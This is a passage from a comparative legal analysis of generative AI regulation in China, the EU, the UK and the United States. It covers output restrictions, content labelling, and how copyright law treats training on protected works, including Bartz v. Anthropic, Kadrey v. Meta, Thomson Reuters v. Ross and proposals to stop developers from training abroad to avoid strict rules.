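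Visible labels are harder to share across countries. Suppose the tea company uses its lighthouse picture in advertisements everywhere. In China the picture would normally need a notice that AI had generated it. In the EU it probably wouldn't, because nobody would mistake a painted lighthouse for a photograph of a real one. California would let the designer decide whether to include a label. Printing the Chinese label worldwide would be legal in most cases, but many customers wouldn't want it on their pictures. A provider will therefore probably switch visible labels on and off by country.

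### What a system may not produce

Some output is unlawful even if it copies nothing and carries every required label. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, restrict output more broadly than the laws of the other three jurisdictions. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, is obscene, or contains false and harmful information.

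The Measures treat the provider as a producer of online content, which makes the provider responsible for what its chatbot writes. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) argued that a service like ChatGPT is both a content producer and a platform, so it needs to control its answers and manage its users.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. If illegal content appears after launch, the provider must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

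Chinese regulators enforce these rules on a large scale. China Daily reports that one recent campaign removed more than 14,000 AI products and over six million pieces of illegal information. Prosecutors have also used criminal law against two developers of the companion chatbot AlienChat, in a pornography case. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court adjourned their appeal hearing in January 2026 to wait for expert opinions.

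Providers have weaker duties towards individuals than towards the regulator, which expects filters to be in place before anyone complains. If a chatbot defames someone, the Supreme People's Court's Opinions make the provider liable only when it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. *Who Is Liable When AI-Generated Content Infringes?* (Zhong, 2026) reports a court official's explanation that providers can't foresee every prompt or check every output in advance.

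The two kinds of duty can still affect each other. When a user sued over inaccurate information from a chatbot, a Chinese court considered whether the provider had strictly reviewed illegal content, explained the tool's limits and taken practical steps to improve accuracy. The court found that the provider had done enough and ruled in its favour, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Another provider lost an appeal in Nanjing over a false statement that damaged someone's reputation, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

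The US Congress could not adopt rules like China's. The First Amendment prevents the government from banning speech because of its message, apart from narrow categories such as obscenity, defamation and incitement to imminent violence. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that covered images which were neither obscene nor made using real children. How far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's own words is less certain. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbot was speech.

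People who publish AI-generated material have clearer protection. In 2024, California passed a law against deceptive AI content about elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged the law, and a federal judge blocked most of it within weeks. The law allowed parody with a disclaimer, but the required lettering would have filled the whole screen of his video.

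A rule requiring a hidden mark in a file is easier to defend, because US courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. The First Amendment also allows some laws against specific harms. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

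The EU and the UK also focus on specific harms. The EU's Digital Omnibus added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems for making "nudified" pictures of people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the UK, possessing or making a realistic computer-generated image of child abuse was a crime long before generative AI. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime there to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one.

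China, the EU, the UK and the United States all penalise at least some sexual deepfakes, so a provider can reasonably block them everywhere. It can't treat political content the same way. A chatbot's refusal to criticise the Communist Party may meet a legal requirement in Shanghai, but no law requires it in California, where users may well resent it.

### Why moving the training doesn't help

These duties apply when a provider offers a service or somebody uses it. The Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt developers who don't offer such services. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Chinese regulators can have it blocked. The EU's AI Act covers providers, wherever they are based, that put a system on the EU market, and it can apply even when only the output is used in the EU. California's law applies only to systems that people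 in the state can use.

Such rules are market-access conditions, which means a product must meet them before a company can sell it in a country, wherever the company made it. If a Chinese provider trains its model in Singapore and then offers it in Shanghai, it needs the same labels, filters and security assessment as if it had trained the model in China. Tab's operator had not trained any model, but the Guangzhou court still held it liable for the pictures its users received.

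The Interim Measures also require providers to use training data from lawful sources, and inspectors can ask where the data came from. A provider that trains abroad must still answer their questions if it wants to sell its service in China.

Models with published weights are harder to regulate because anyone can download and run them without the original provider's filters or watermarks. The EU's marking duty applies to open-source systems too, and California requires providers to revoke a customer's licence if they learn that the customer has disabled the system's ability to add disclosures. Neither rule can do much to stop someone from running the model privately and removing the marks. Regulators would have to find that person or rely on the platforms where the pictures appear, and both tasks would be the same wherever the developer trained the model.

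## What may be copied to train a model

A developer needs a legal basis for copying works to train a model, even if the model never produces anything that resembles them. In the United States, developers rely on fair use. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, but rightsholders can opt out of it. The UK allows mining without permission only for non-commercial research. China's copyright statute has no exception for training, and its courts have said little about the subject so far.

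### The four fair use factors

A US court weighs four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying was fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor is decisive, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.

Lawyers in AI cases argue most about purpose and market harm. When weighing purpose, judges favour a "transformative" use, one that serves a different end from the original or changes its character. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine without paying the photographer whose picture he had worked from. Both pictures illustrated magazine stories about Prince, so their purpose was much the same. The Court ruled only on that licence, not on whether Warhol had been free to make the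 portrait. AI companies and rightsholders now disagree about whether training a model is likewise a separate use from selling the finished product.

To assess market harm, judges consider whether the use could replace sales of the original, or licences that its owner would normally sell. The nature of the work and the amount copied have mattered less in AI cases. Novels and photographs get more protection than factual writing. Copying a whole work usually counts against the defendant, but judges allow it if the purpose requires it. Google scanned millions of whole books to build a search tool that shows short extracts, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this was fair use.

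### Anthropic's books and Meta's books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to the training of language models. Each ruled that it was fair use in the case before him, but they disagreed about piracy and market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw away the originals. It kept the files in a central library and chose books from it for training.

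Judge William Alsup considered each of these uses separately. He found the training highly transformative and compared Claude to a person who reads widely to learn to write. The authors hadn't claimed Claude gave its users copies of their books. Scanning the printed books was also fair, since Anthropic had paid for each one and replaced it with a single file. But the library of pirated books was not fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Anthropic could have bought those books, and it kept the files even after deciding not to train on them.

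Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies, against a class of authors and publishers who owned roughly 480,000 works. Statutory damages could have ranged from about $360 million to about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

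The sum is a poor guide to the price of training on books, though Mills calls it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. A company that bought one used copy of each would have spent far less and, under Alsup's ruling, could have trained on them all. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

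In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models, which Meta had trained partly on books from pirate sites. Judge Vince Chhabria found this use highly transformative too, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). He rejected their two main arguments. The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but in tests it never produced more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was that they had lost licence fees for training, which Chhabria considered circular because they are entitled to such fees only if training without a licence is unlawful.

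Chhabria thought that a different argument, known as market dilution, could often succeed. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which can reduce what human novelists earn even if none of them copies a particular book. He wrote that unlicensed training would be unlawful in many circumstances for this reason. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely raised the argument and had no evidence for it, so Meta won.

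Alsup had dismissed the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing books. Chhabria answered that no schoolchild can produce competing works as quickly or in such numbers as a model can. He is right that the scale is different, but it is less clear that copyright law protects an author from competitors who copy none of her work.

The judges also treated piracy differently. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, whereas Alsup treated building a permanent library as a separate use. A company that downloads pirated books purely to train on them could therefore win before Chhabria and lose before Alsup.

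Both rulings depend on the evidence in their own cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out. The month before, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against an AI developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

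Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them. To train the system, Ross also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

The contractor's staff based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its research service, Westlaw. The "great" answers were mostly the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Ross advertised its product as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

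The judges held that 2,243 of the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was unfair. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains their reasoning. Ross argued that its purpose was different because it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The judges looked instead at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that does the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

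The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, because they are published and largely factual. The amount copied did not favour Ross, even though it was only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because each headnote is a complete work. Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because this was easier, and the judges said that "ease is not a justification for copying". Market harm also favoured Thomson Reuters, since Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

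Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that Ross's system was not generative. It only returned existing passages. Jahner (2026) explained before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that the case also differs from those against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because headnotes are less creative than novels and Ross competed directly with the company whose work it copied. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California and New York, where most of the large generative AI cases are.

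Its reasoning could still have an effect there. Lawyers expect to test it almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that generative AI companies should worry. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision, partly for its treatment of merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways.

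The ruling should worry some AI companies more than others. A general chatbot translates emails and writes code, which are very different purposes from that of any novel in its training data. Its developer can also argue that it needed modern prose and had no free substitute on the scale of the ten million opinions Ross had. A company is much closer to Ross if it trains on a newspaper's archive to sell news summaries, or if it downloads a pirated book because buying it would take longer.

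According to Reed Smith, the same appeals court had found in April 2026 that the website UpCodes would probably win on fair use for publishing technical standards that are part of building law. So the court was open to some fair use defenses, and the decisive point against Ross seems to have been that it copied a competitor's work in order to replace that competitor.

### The US government and the OpenAI case

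In its 20 March 2026 recommendations to Congress for a national AI framework, the White House said it believes that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rightsholders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, though such a law would not specify when a developer needs a licence.

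On 1 September the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a New York case that combines about a dozen lawsuits, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. The department argues that training a language model on articles and books serves a different purpose from the originals, because the model learns statistical patterns from them, whereas the originals inform or entertain readers. It also wants the judge to consider training separately from the model's outputs, so that an infringing output would not make the training unlawful.

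*United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice calls the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". In the department's view, a new work in the same genre does no harm that copyright law recognises unless it is substantially similar to the original. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag broadly agrees, and adds in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that Judge Chhabria discussed dilution without full argument from the parties and that his decision didn't depend on it.

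The Justice Department also argued on policy grounds that compulsory licensing would put US companies at a competitive disadvantage and that only the largest companies could afford the fees (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Cost is a reasonable concern for start-ups, but an odd argument for defending OpenAI and Microsoft, which could pay. Sag makes the stronger objection that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for the billions of works a leading model needs. Rightsholders can reply that AI companies already sign licences with large publishers. However, those licences cover only a small part of the data, and it is hard to see how a developer could find and pay the author of every web page.

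The brief doesn't bind the judge, Sidney Stein. It also predates the Third Circuit's decision, which is hard to reconcile with judging training separately from the product. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the brief with recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, under which developers should respect European opt-outs wherever they train.

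Both sides have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). As of that month, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Claimants filed eight more AI copyright lawsuits in November (Harfield, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*).

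### The EU's two mining exceptions

The EU legislated on data mining before generative AI became a commercial product. Its 2019 Copyright Directive, which member states implement in national law, defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Two of its articles allow copying for this purpose without permission.

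Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries to mine works for scientific research. Rightsholders can't opt out, and contracts can't override this permission. Article 4 allows anyone to mine works for any purpose, including commercial use, but rightsholders can opt out.

Both articles require lawful access to the work, which can come from a subscription, a licence or free availability online. A company can't use Article 4 to get past a paywall. A pirated copy presumably doesn't provide lawful access, so a European court would probably reject the downloads that Chhabria accepted, whether or not the authors had opted out.

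Under Article 4, a rightsholder opts out by expressly reserving, "in an appropriate manner", the right to mine the work. For works publicly available online, the directive's example is machine-readable means. Many websites use a robots.txt file, which specifies the pages automated crawlers may visit.

German judges considered what counts as machine-readable in a case against LAION, the non-profit behind the picture collection used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION had downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check whether the accompanying text matched it. The website's terms, written in ordinary sentences, prohibited automated downloads.

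Kneschke lost in a Hamburg appeal court in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026), the judges held that both exceptions covered LAION's copying. Kneschke couldn't rely on the website's terms because he hadn't shown that they were machine-readable when LAION downloaded the picture in 2021. Current language models can read such terms easily, so a rightsholder in a later case could argue that terms written in ordinary sentences now count as machine-readable. Developers would reply that they need a standard signal that a crawler can check on millions of sites.

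Even a clear opt-out signal has limits. A robots.txt file controls access to pages rather than to individual works, and a photographer can't edit the file on a client's site that displays her pictures. If someone else posts her picture on a site with no restrictions, a crawler will find no opt-out there. Opting out also does little about models that developers have already trained.

It is also unclear whether Article 4 covers training itself. The Hamburg judges ruled only on preparing a dataset. The AI Act implies that Article 4 is relevant, since it requires providers to respect opt-outs. But in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics, a Munich court held that the exceptions cover preparatory analysis but not a model that has memorised the works. Because simple prompts produced the lyrics, the court inferred that the model contained copies of them. OpenAI has appealed. If other courts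 follow Munich, a developer could respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright because its model had memorised a song. The English High Court found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain copies of the works, although the evidence of memorisation in that case was different.

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training involves reproducing works and whether Article 4 covers that reproduction. The ruling could give all member states the same answer.

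### Making developers show what they used

An opt-out is of little use to an author who can't find out whether a developer ignored it. To address this, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 demanding detailed lists of every copyrighted work that a provider used for training or retrieval-augmented generation, according to Jones Day's *Navigating Copyright in the Age of Generative AI*. Parliament also wants courts to presume that a provider used the claimant's work if it hasn't fully complied with its transparency duties, unless it proves otherwise.

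Parliament also wants the EU's intellectual property office to keep a register of opt-outs, which would help photographers whose pictures appear on other people's sites. It favours voluntary collective licences for each creative sector and opposes a flat fee that would let AI companies use everything. It would apply these rules to every model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it.

None of this is law. Parliament can't propose legislation itself, only ask the European Commission to do so. A list of every work may be impractical for a model trained on billions of web pages, since many pages don't identify their authors. A searchable list of web addresses would be easier to produce and would answer most authors' questions.

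The French Senate went further on the burden of proof. On 8 April 2026 it passed a bill under which a court would presume that a provider used a work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output makes this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it hadn't used the work. Under Parliament's proposal, a provider could avoid the presumption by publishing what the rules require, but the French bill has no such exemption. The bill would also apply to lawsuits already under way when it takes effect. It still needs the National Assembly's approval to become law.

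An author who gets a chatbot to summarise her novel might meet the French test. The provider could answer that the model had learned the plot from reviews, but it would need good records of the training data to prove this. That requirement seems fair to a provider that has the records, but harsh on a small company that adapted somebody else's model and may not have them.

Presuming that the provider used the novel does not establish infringement, because the provider can still rely on Article 4 if it had lawful access and the author had not opted out. The proposals would therefore mainly help authors who had opted out and publishers whose books the provider took from pirate sites.

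### The UK's research exception

Since 2014, UK law has let researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. They need lawful access to the works and must normally acknowledge the source. A university can analyse the journals it subscribes to, for example, and the publisher can't forbid this in the subscription contract. A company that trains a commercial model in the UK can't use the exception, so it generally needs a licence for the works it copies. The exception doesn't let the university pass its copies to such a company.

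In December 2024 the UK Government consulted on four options: leave copyright law unchanged, require licences in all cases, introduce a broad exception for data mining, or introduce an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. It preferred the last option, which would have brought UK law close to Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive.

The UK's consultation received 11,520 responses, and most respondents rejected the proposed copyright exception with an opt-out. Many creative workers and companies thought that the exception would devalue their work and that opting out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers considered the plan more restrictive than other countries' rules, so they doubted that it would attract AI development to the UK.

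In its March 2026 report, the UK Government withdrew its support for the opt-out, citing strong opposition, limited evidence on how copyright affects AI development, and fast-moving litigation and licensing abroad. Most responses came from the creative industries, many of them based on template letters, so the totals are a poor measure of public opinion. Still, there was little reason to support an opt-out that few rightsholders would trust and that developers considered inadequate.

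The government has not chosen a replacement. It proposes to gather more evidence and work with industry to develop best practice on transparency, and it will not intervene in the licensing market for now. More than 90 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to disclose their training sources, according to Jones Day, but the government has not made disclosure compulsory.

For now, the UK has the strictest written rule of the four on commercial training, but no court has applied it to a generative model. Getty's claim against Stability AI could have been the first test, but Getty withdrew it. The rule may mostly affect British start-ups that train their models in the UK.

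### China's rules for training

China's Interim Measures require providers to use lawful sources of training data and to respect other people's intellectual property when they train. Under the technical standard for the security assessment before launch, a provider should also make someone responsible for intellectual property in its training data, check for infringement risks before training, and leave out any material found to infringe.

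The Copyright Law, not the Interim Measures, determines when training infringes copyright. It lists the uses that need no permission, such as private study and news reporting. DLA Piper notes that none of them expressly covers data mining or AI training. Read literally, the law seems to require a licence for most commercial training, much as UK law does.

Chinese judges may not read it so literally. In December 2024 the appeal court that upheld the Hangzhou Ultraman decision also commented on training in general, suggesting that it could be fair if there is no evidence that the developer aims to use the works' original expression, interferes with their normal use or unreasonably harms the owner's interests. The last two conditions come from the Berne Convention's three-step test. The platform still lost the case, and the court's comment doesn't bind other judges.

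Two pending lawsuits could provide clearer answers. As of April 2026, according to DLA Piper, a group of artists was suing the social media platform Xiaohongshu in the Beijing Internet Court over an image model trained on their work, and the streaming company iQIYI was suing the AI company MiniMax in Shanghai over its use of films and television programmes.

*Copyright Implications and Legal Responses to AI Training*, which also discusses the Ultraman cases, argues for lenient rules on training and firmer control over outputs. Its main reason is that a model that learns how illustrators draw armour takes only a style, which the illustrators never owned. If the model then draws Ultraman, the licensee can sue over that picture. The article argues that copies developers store are a greater concern than those that exist only for a moment during training, which have little economic value of their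 own. It proposes a specific exception for training, provided that creators share in the benefits and the law deals with AI output that replaces their work.

Enforcing copyright against a model's outputs rather than its training has practical advantages. A copyright owner can see an infringing output, but not what a developer copied on a private server. A court can also order a keyword filter, as the Guangzhou court did, much more easily than it can order a company to remove one fictional character from a finished model.

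The approach works less well for the artists suing Xiaohongshu. A filter can block a famous character, but it can't do much for an illustrator who loses commissions to pictures that merely resemble her style, because those pictures might not infringe her copyright. Chhabria's dilution argument addresses the same loss. Compensating the illustrator would require rules on training or a levy, as the article's condition about sharing the benefits seems to reflect.

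### Wide gaps and narrow ones

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on a free news site whose robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers. In the EU, the file counts as an opt-out, so the company needs a licence. In the UK, it needs a licence with or without the file. In the United States, the file doesn't determine whether the copying is fair use, which would depend largely on whether the chatbot competes with the news site. In China, the company would have no written exception, but it might persuade a court to tolerate the training.

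If the publisher removes the restriction, the company can probably copy the site without asking under EU law, but still not under UK law. The two systems differ most when a rightsholder does nothing, which matters because most people who post pictures or text online never consider opting out.

| | Who owns the output | Marking | Who answers for an infringing output | Training without permission |
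|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | People own what they add; prompts alone are not enough, in the Copyright Office's view | Mainly state law; hidden marks from large providers in California | Whoever made the copy; others mainly if they intended the infringement | Depends on fair use; courts have gone both ways |
| EU | People own their creative choices; the top court has not ruled on prompts | Hidden marks from providers; visible disclosure of deepfakes and some text | Depends on national courts; German courts have held providers liable | Allowed for mining with lawful access unless the owner opts out; unsettled for training itself |
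| UK | Similar to the EU, plus protection for computer-generated works until repeal | No general duty | Whoever copied or authorised the copying; untested for AI | Allowed only for non-commercial research |
| China | Users can own prompted images if they prove enough creative input | Hidden and visible labels | Depends on fault and control over the output | No written exception; one appeal court has suggested leniency |

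Ownership rules differ fairly little for businesses that edit what they generate, but more for images made by prompts alone. Liability for a recognisable copy also looks broadly similar, because a provider could face a claim over Ultraman in any of the four jurisdictions, though the damages differ enormously. Rules on hidden marks are largely compatible, but rules on visible labels and restrictions on political content are not.

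Written rules on training differ widely between countries, probably most between the UK and the United States. How much they differ in practice depends on future court rulings. A broad ruling against OpenAI would bring US law closer to the UK's, while a ruling for MiniMax could bring Chinese law closer to what OpenAI wants.

Differences between countries' training rules are also harder for a provider to manage than the other differences. A provider can turn labels and filters on or off based on a user's location, but it can't do the same with the works it copied to train the model. To satisfy the strictest country's training rules, it would have to train a separate model for that country or follow those rules for all its users.

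## The case that the legal differences should be closed

A developer that doesn't want to follow the strictest country's training rules can train its model in a more permissive country. People who want to close the legal differences fear that strict countries will then lose both the training work and the protection their copyright laws were meant to give. Some want common international rules, while others want each country to keep a model off its market unless the developer followed that country's training rules.

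### How a strict country loses twice

Rättzén starts from the loophole in territoriality that lets a developer train in a permissive country and sell the finished model in strict ones. Copyright owners in the strict countries can still sue if the model reproduces their works, but such reproduction seems to be uncommon. Rättzén cites a test of Stable Diffusion in which about 1.2 per cent of 100,000 sampled captions led to possible duplicates of training images. Most outputs compete with the owners' works without copying them, so he thinks copyright in the strict country becomes "worthless" against such a developer.

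A country with strict copyright rules may also lose AI training to other countries. OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that copyright barriers could "drive innovation to a foreign jurisdiction with relaxed copyright constraints".

The UK already shows part of this pattern. Large AI companies told the UK Government that they train their foundation models abroad, usually in the United States. Small British companies often adapt those models by training them further on specialist data, and the government thinks they are less able to do this work abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 account of UK AI regulation, notes that UK copyright law restricts this further training even when the original model comes from another country. A British start-up may therefore need a licence to train on a novel that an American developer copied without one. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee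 warned of "long-term dependence on opaque models trained overseas", according to UKTN's *Lords warn against AI threat to powerhouse creative sector* (2026).

British authors lose protection whether or not developers move. They can't use UK law against copying in Virginia, even if American developers would have trained at home anyway. The separate claim that the UK loses AI training to other countries requires evidence that copyright affected developers' choice of country.

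### A treaty modelled on patents

Rättzén's main proposal comes from patent law. A process patent protects a way of making something. A rival could once use the process in a country where the inventor had no patent, then import the goods into a country where the patent applied. Many countries now let the patent owner sue over such imports. The Paris Convention, an international treaty on patents and trademarks, lets the importing country apply its own law to the goods even if the process was free to use where they were made. It doesn't require any country to offer this protection.

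Rättzén drafts a similar right for copyright. Anyone who put a model on a country's market would be liable if its development had involved the unauthorized automated use of works protected in that country, wherever that use took place. Each country could add its own exceptions. The Berne Convention may prohibit such a right, so he thinks states may need to revise the copyright treaties to allow it.

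Under this scheme, training in a permissive country would no longer help a developer sell in a strict one. The United States could keep fair use for models sold at home, but it would have to accept that a German court could penalise a company for copying done in Virginia. American officials could object that this exports German law. Supporters can reply that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that American courts would gain the same power over models trained in Germany.

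That reply is reasonable but limited, and it gives the United States an easy way to refuse. Rättzén acknowledges that the comparison with patents is imperfect. Hardly anyone disputes that infringing a valid patent is wrong, but countries disagree about whether unlicensed training is wrong. Patent owners must also register their rights in each country, while copyright is automatic, so a developer could face claims over billions of works that aren't in any register.

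States could instead agree on which country's law applies. Poesen considers using the law of the country whose server held the copied work, but then owners could move their works to servers in strict countries. If the law of the developer's home country applied, the developer could move to a country with looser rules. He suggests using the law of the place where the infringement has its effects, which would probably include the EU if a company trained a model on works protected there and then sold it there. Moving servers wouldn't avoid this test, but a model sold worldwide has effects almost everywhere, so many countries' laws could apply at once.

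### Shared standards and licences

Governments could also leave their copyright laws as they are and agree on practical tools, but they have made little progress on this. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), a study of copyright and academic publishing, finds that the OECD, UNESCO and G7 frameworks on AI defer to existing copyright laws. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a March resolution of the European Parliament, calls for international convergence and a global regulatory framework, partly because inconsistent rules on who can own AI output may encourage regulatory arbitrage. This reason is the weakest part of Parliament's case, since a company's rights in its AI-generated pictures in a given country are the same wherever the company is based.

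The EU has made more progress on standards for its own market. The European Commission is helping developers and rightsholders agree on machine-readable opt-out signals, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It is also finishing a study of an opt-out register, which would identify works by digital fingerprint.

Providers must also publish a summary of their training data. It should name their crawlers and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped. Smaller companies should list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that this summary is the only routine source of information for rightsholders, who can't inspect the training data.

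If other countries adopted the same signals and summaries, authors could opt out once and check every provider's disclosures in the same format. Developers would have one set of instructions to follow, which would make it cheaper to comply with strict rules. But an American developer could still ignore the opt-out signal if the copying was fair use, so training under looser rules would keep most of its advantage.

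Shared licences could do more, because a developer with permission to copy a work in every country does not need to look for a lenient one. Rättzén notes that each owner's stake in a model trained on a billion works is tiny, so licences would probably have to be collective. Denmark has proposed a collective licensing scheme for AI training. But such schemes normally apply in only one country, and the EU had to pass a law in 2014 to make cross-border licences for online music work.

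According to LexBlog, India is considering a different approach, which would let developers copy works without permission but require them to pay royalties once they commercialised their AI systems. If the royalty depended on sales in India, a developer couldn't avoid it by training in Singapore. Other governments would not have to change their own laws, although their companies would be paying for copying that may be free at home. Those governments could fairly call that an export of Indian law, and India could answer that it was charging only for access to Indian customers.

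### Making the rules follow the product

A market-access condition for copyright doesn't need other governments' agreement. Supporters think it removes the reward for arbitrage without having to police servers abroad.

Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act takes this approach, though lawyers disagree about its legal force. Poesen lists Peukert, Rosati, and Stieper and Denga among the scholars who think the Act extends EU copyright rules to models trained elsewhere and sold in the EU. They argue that requiring providers to have a copyright policy would be pointless if providers didn't also have to comply with EU copyright law.

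The European Parliament wants to make the condition explicit. Its resolution would bar generative models and systems from the EU market if their developers had not complied with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. It would apply similar rules to retrieval-augmented generation and to companies that adapt someone else's model. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In its reply, the Commission doesn't take up the proposed ban but says that a review of the 2019 Copyright Directive is under way.

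In the UK, the cross-bench peer Baroness Kidron proposed a similar condition in amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The amendments covered web crawlers and general-purpose models that had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market, according to HSF Kramer's *Data Use and Access Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025). Operators would have had to follow UK copyright law wherever they trained, and to disclose the web addresses they had scraped. The News Media Association, which represents UK news publishers, supported the amendments partly because they would stop foreign companies from gaining an advantage over British start-ups by training abroad.

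The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords six times. Matheson's *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns* reports that it passed without any substantive rules on the use of copyright material by AI models. Such rules remain popular with rightsholders. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*, the most popular option in the UK Government's consultation was to require licences for all AI development, including for models trained abroad. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* says this could be done by extending the rules on importing infringing copies or by regulating AI models as the EU does. The government has promised only to keep monitoring developments overseas.

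A condition of this kind works only if the market is worth the cost of complying. The EU has hundreds of millions of consumers, and developers usually train a large model only once. In Rättzén's best case, they would therefore follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere, though their models could be less capable if those rules left less data to train on. In his worst case, they would abandon some markets. Developers are more likely to abandon the UK than the EU because the UK is a smaller market with a stricter rule.

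Rättzén wants the loophole closed but is one of the main critics of using a market-access condition to close it. He argues that such a condition conflicts with territoriality and may breach the Berne Convention. If several countries applied their own copyright rules to the same training run, the developer might be unable to satisfy them all. He quotes a US appeals court that refused to apply American copyright law to acts abroad, partly because doing so might offend other countries by "effectively displacing their law".

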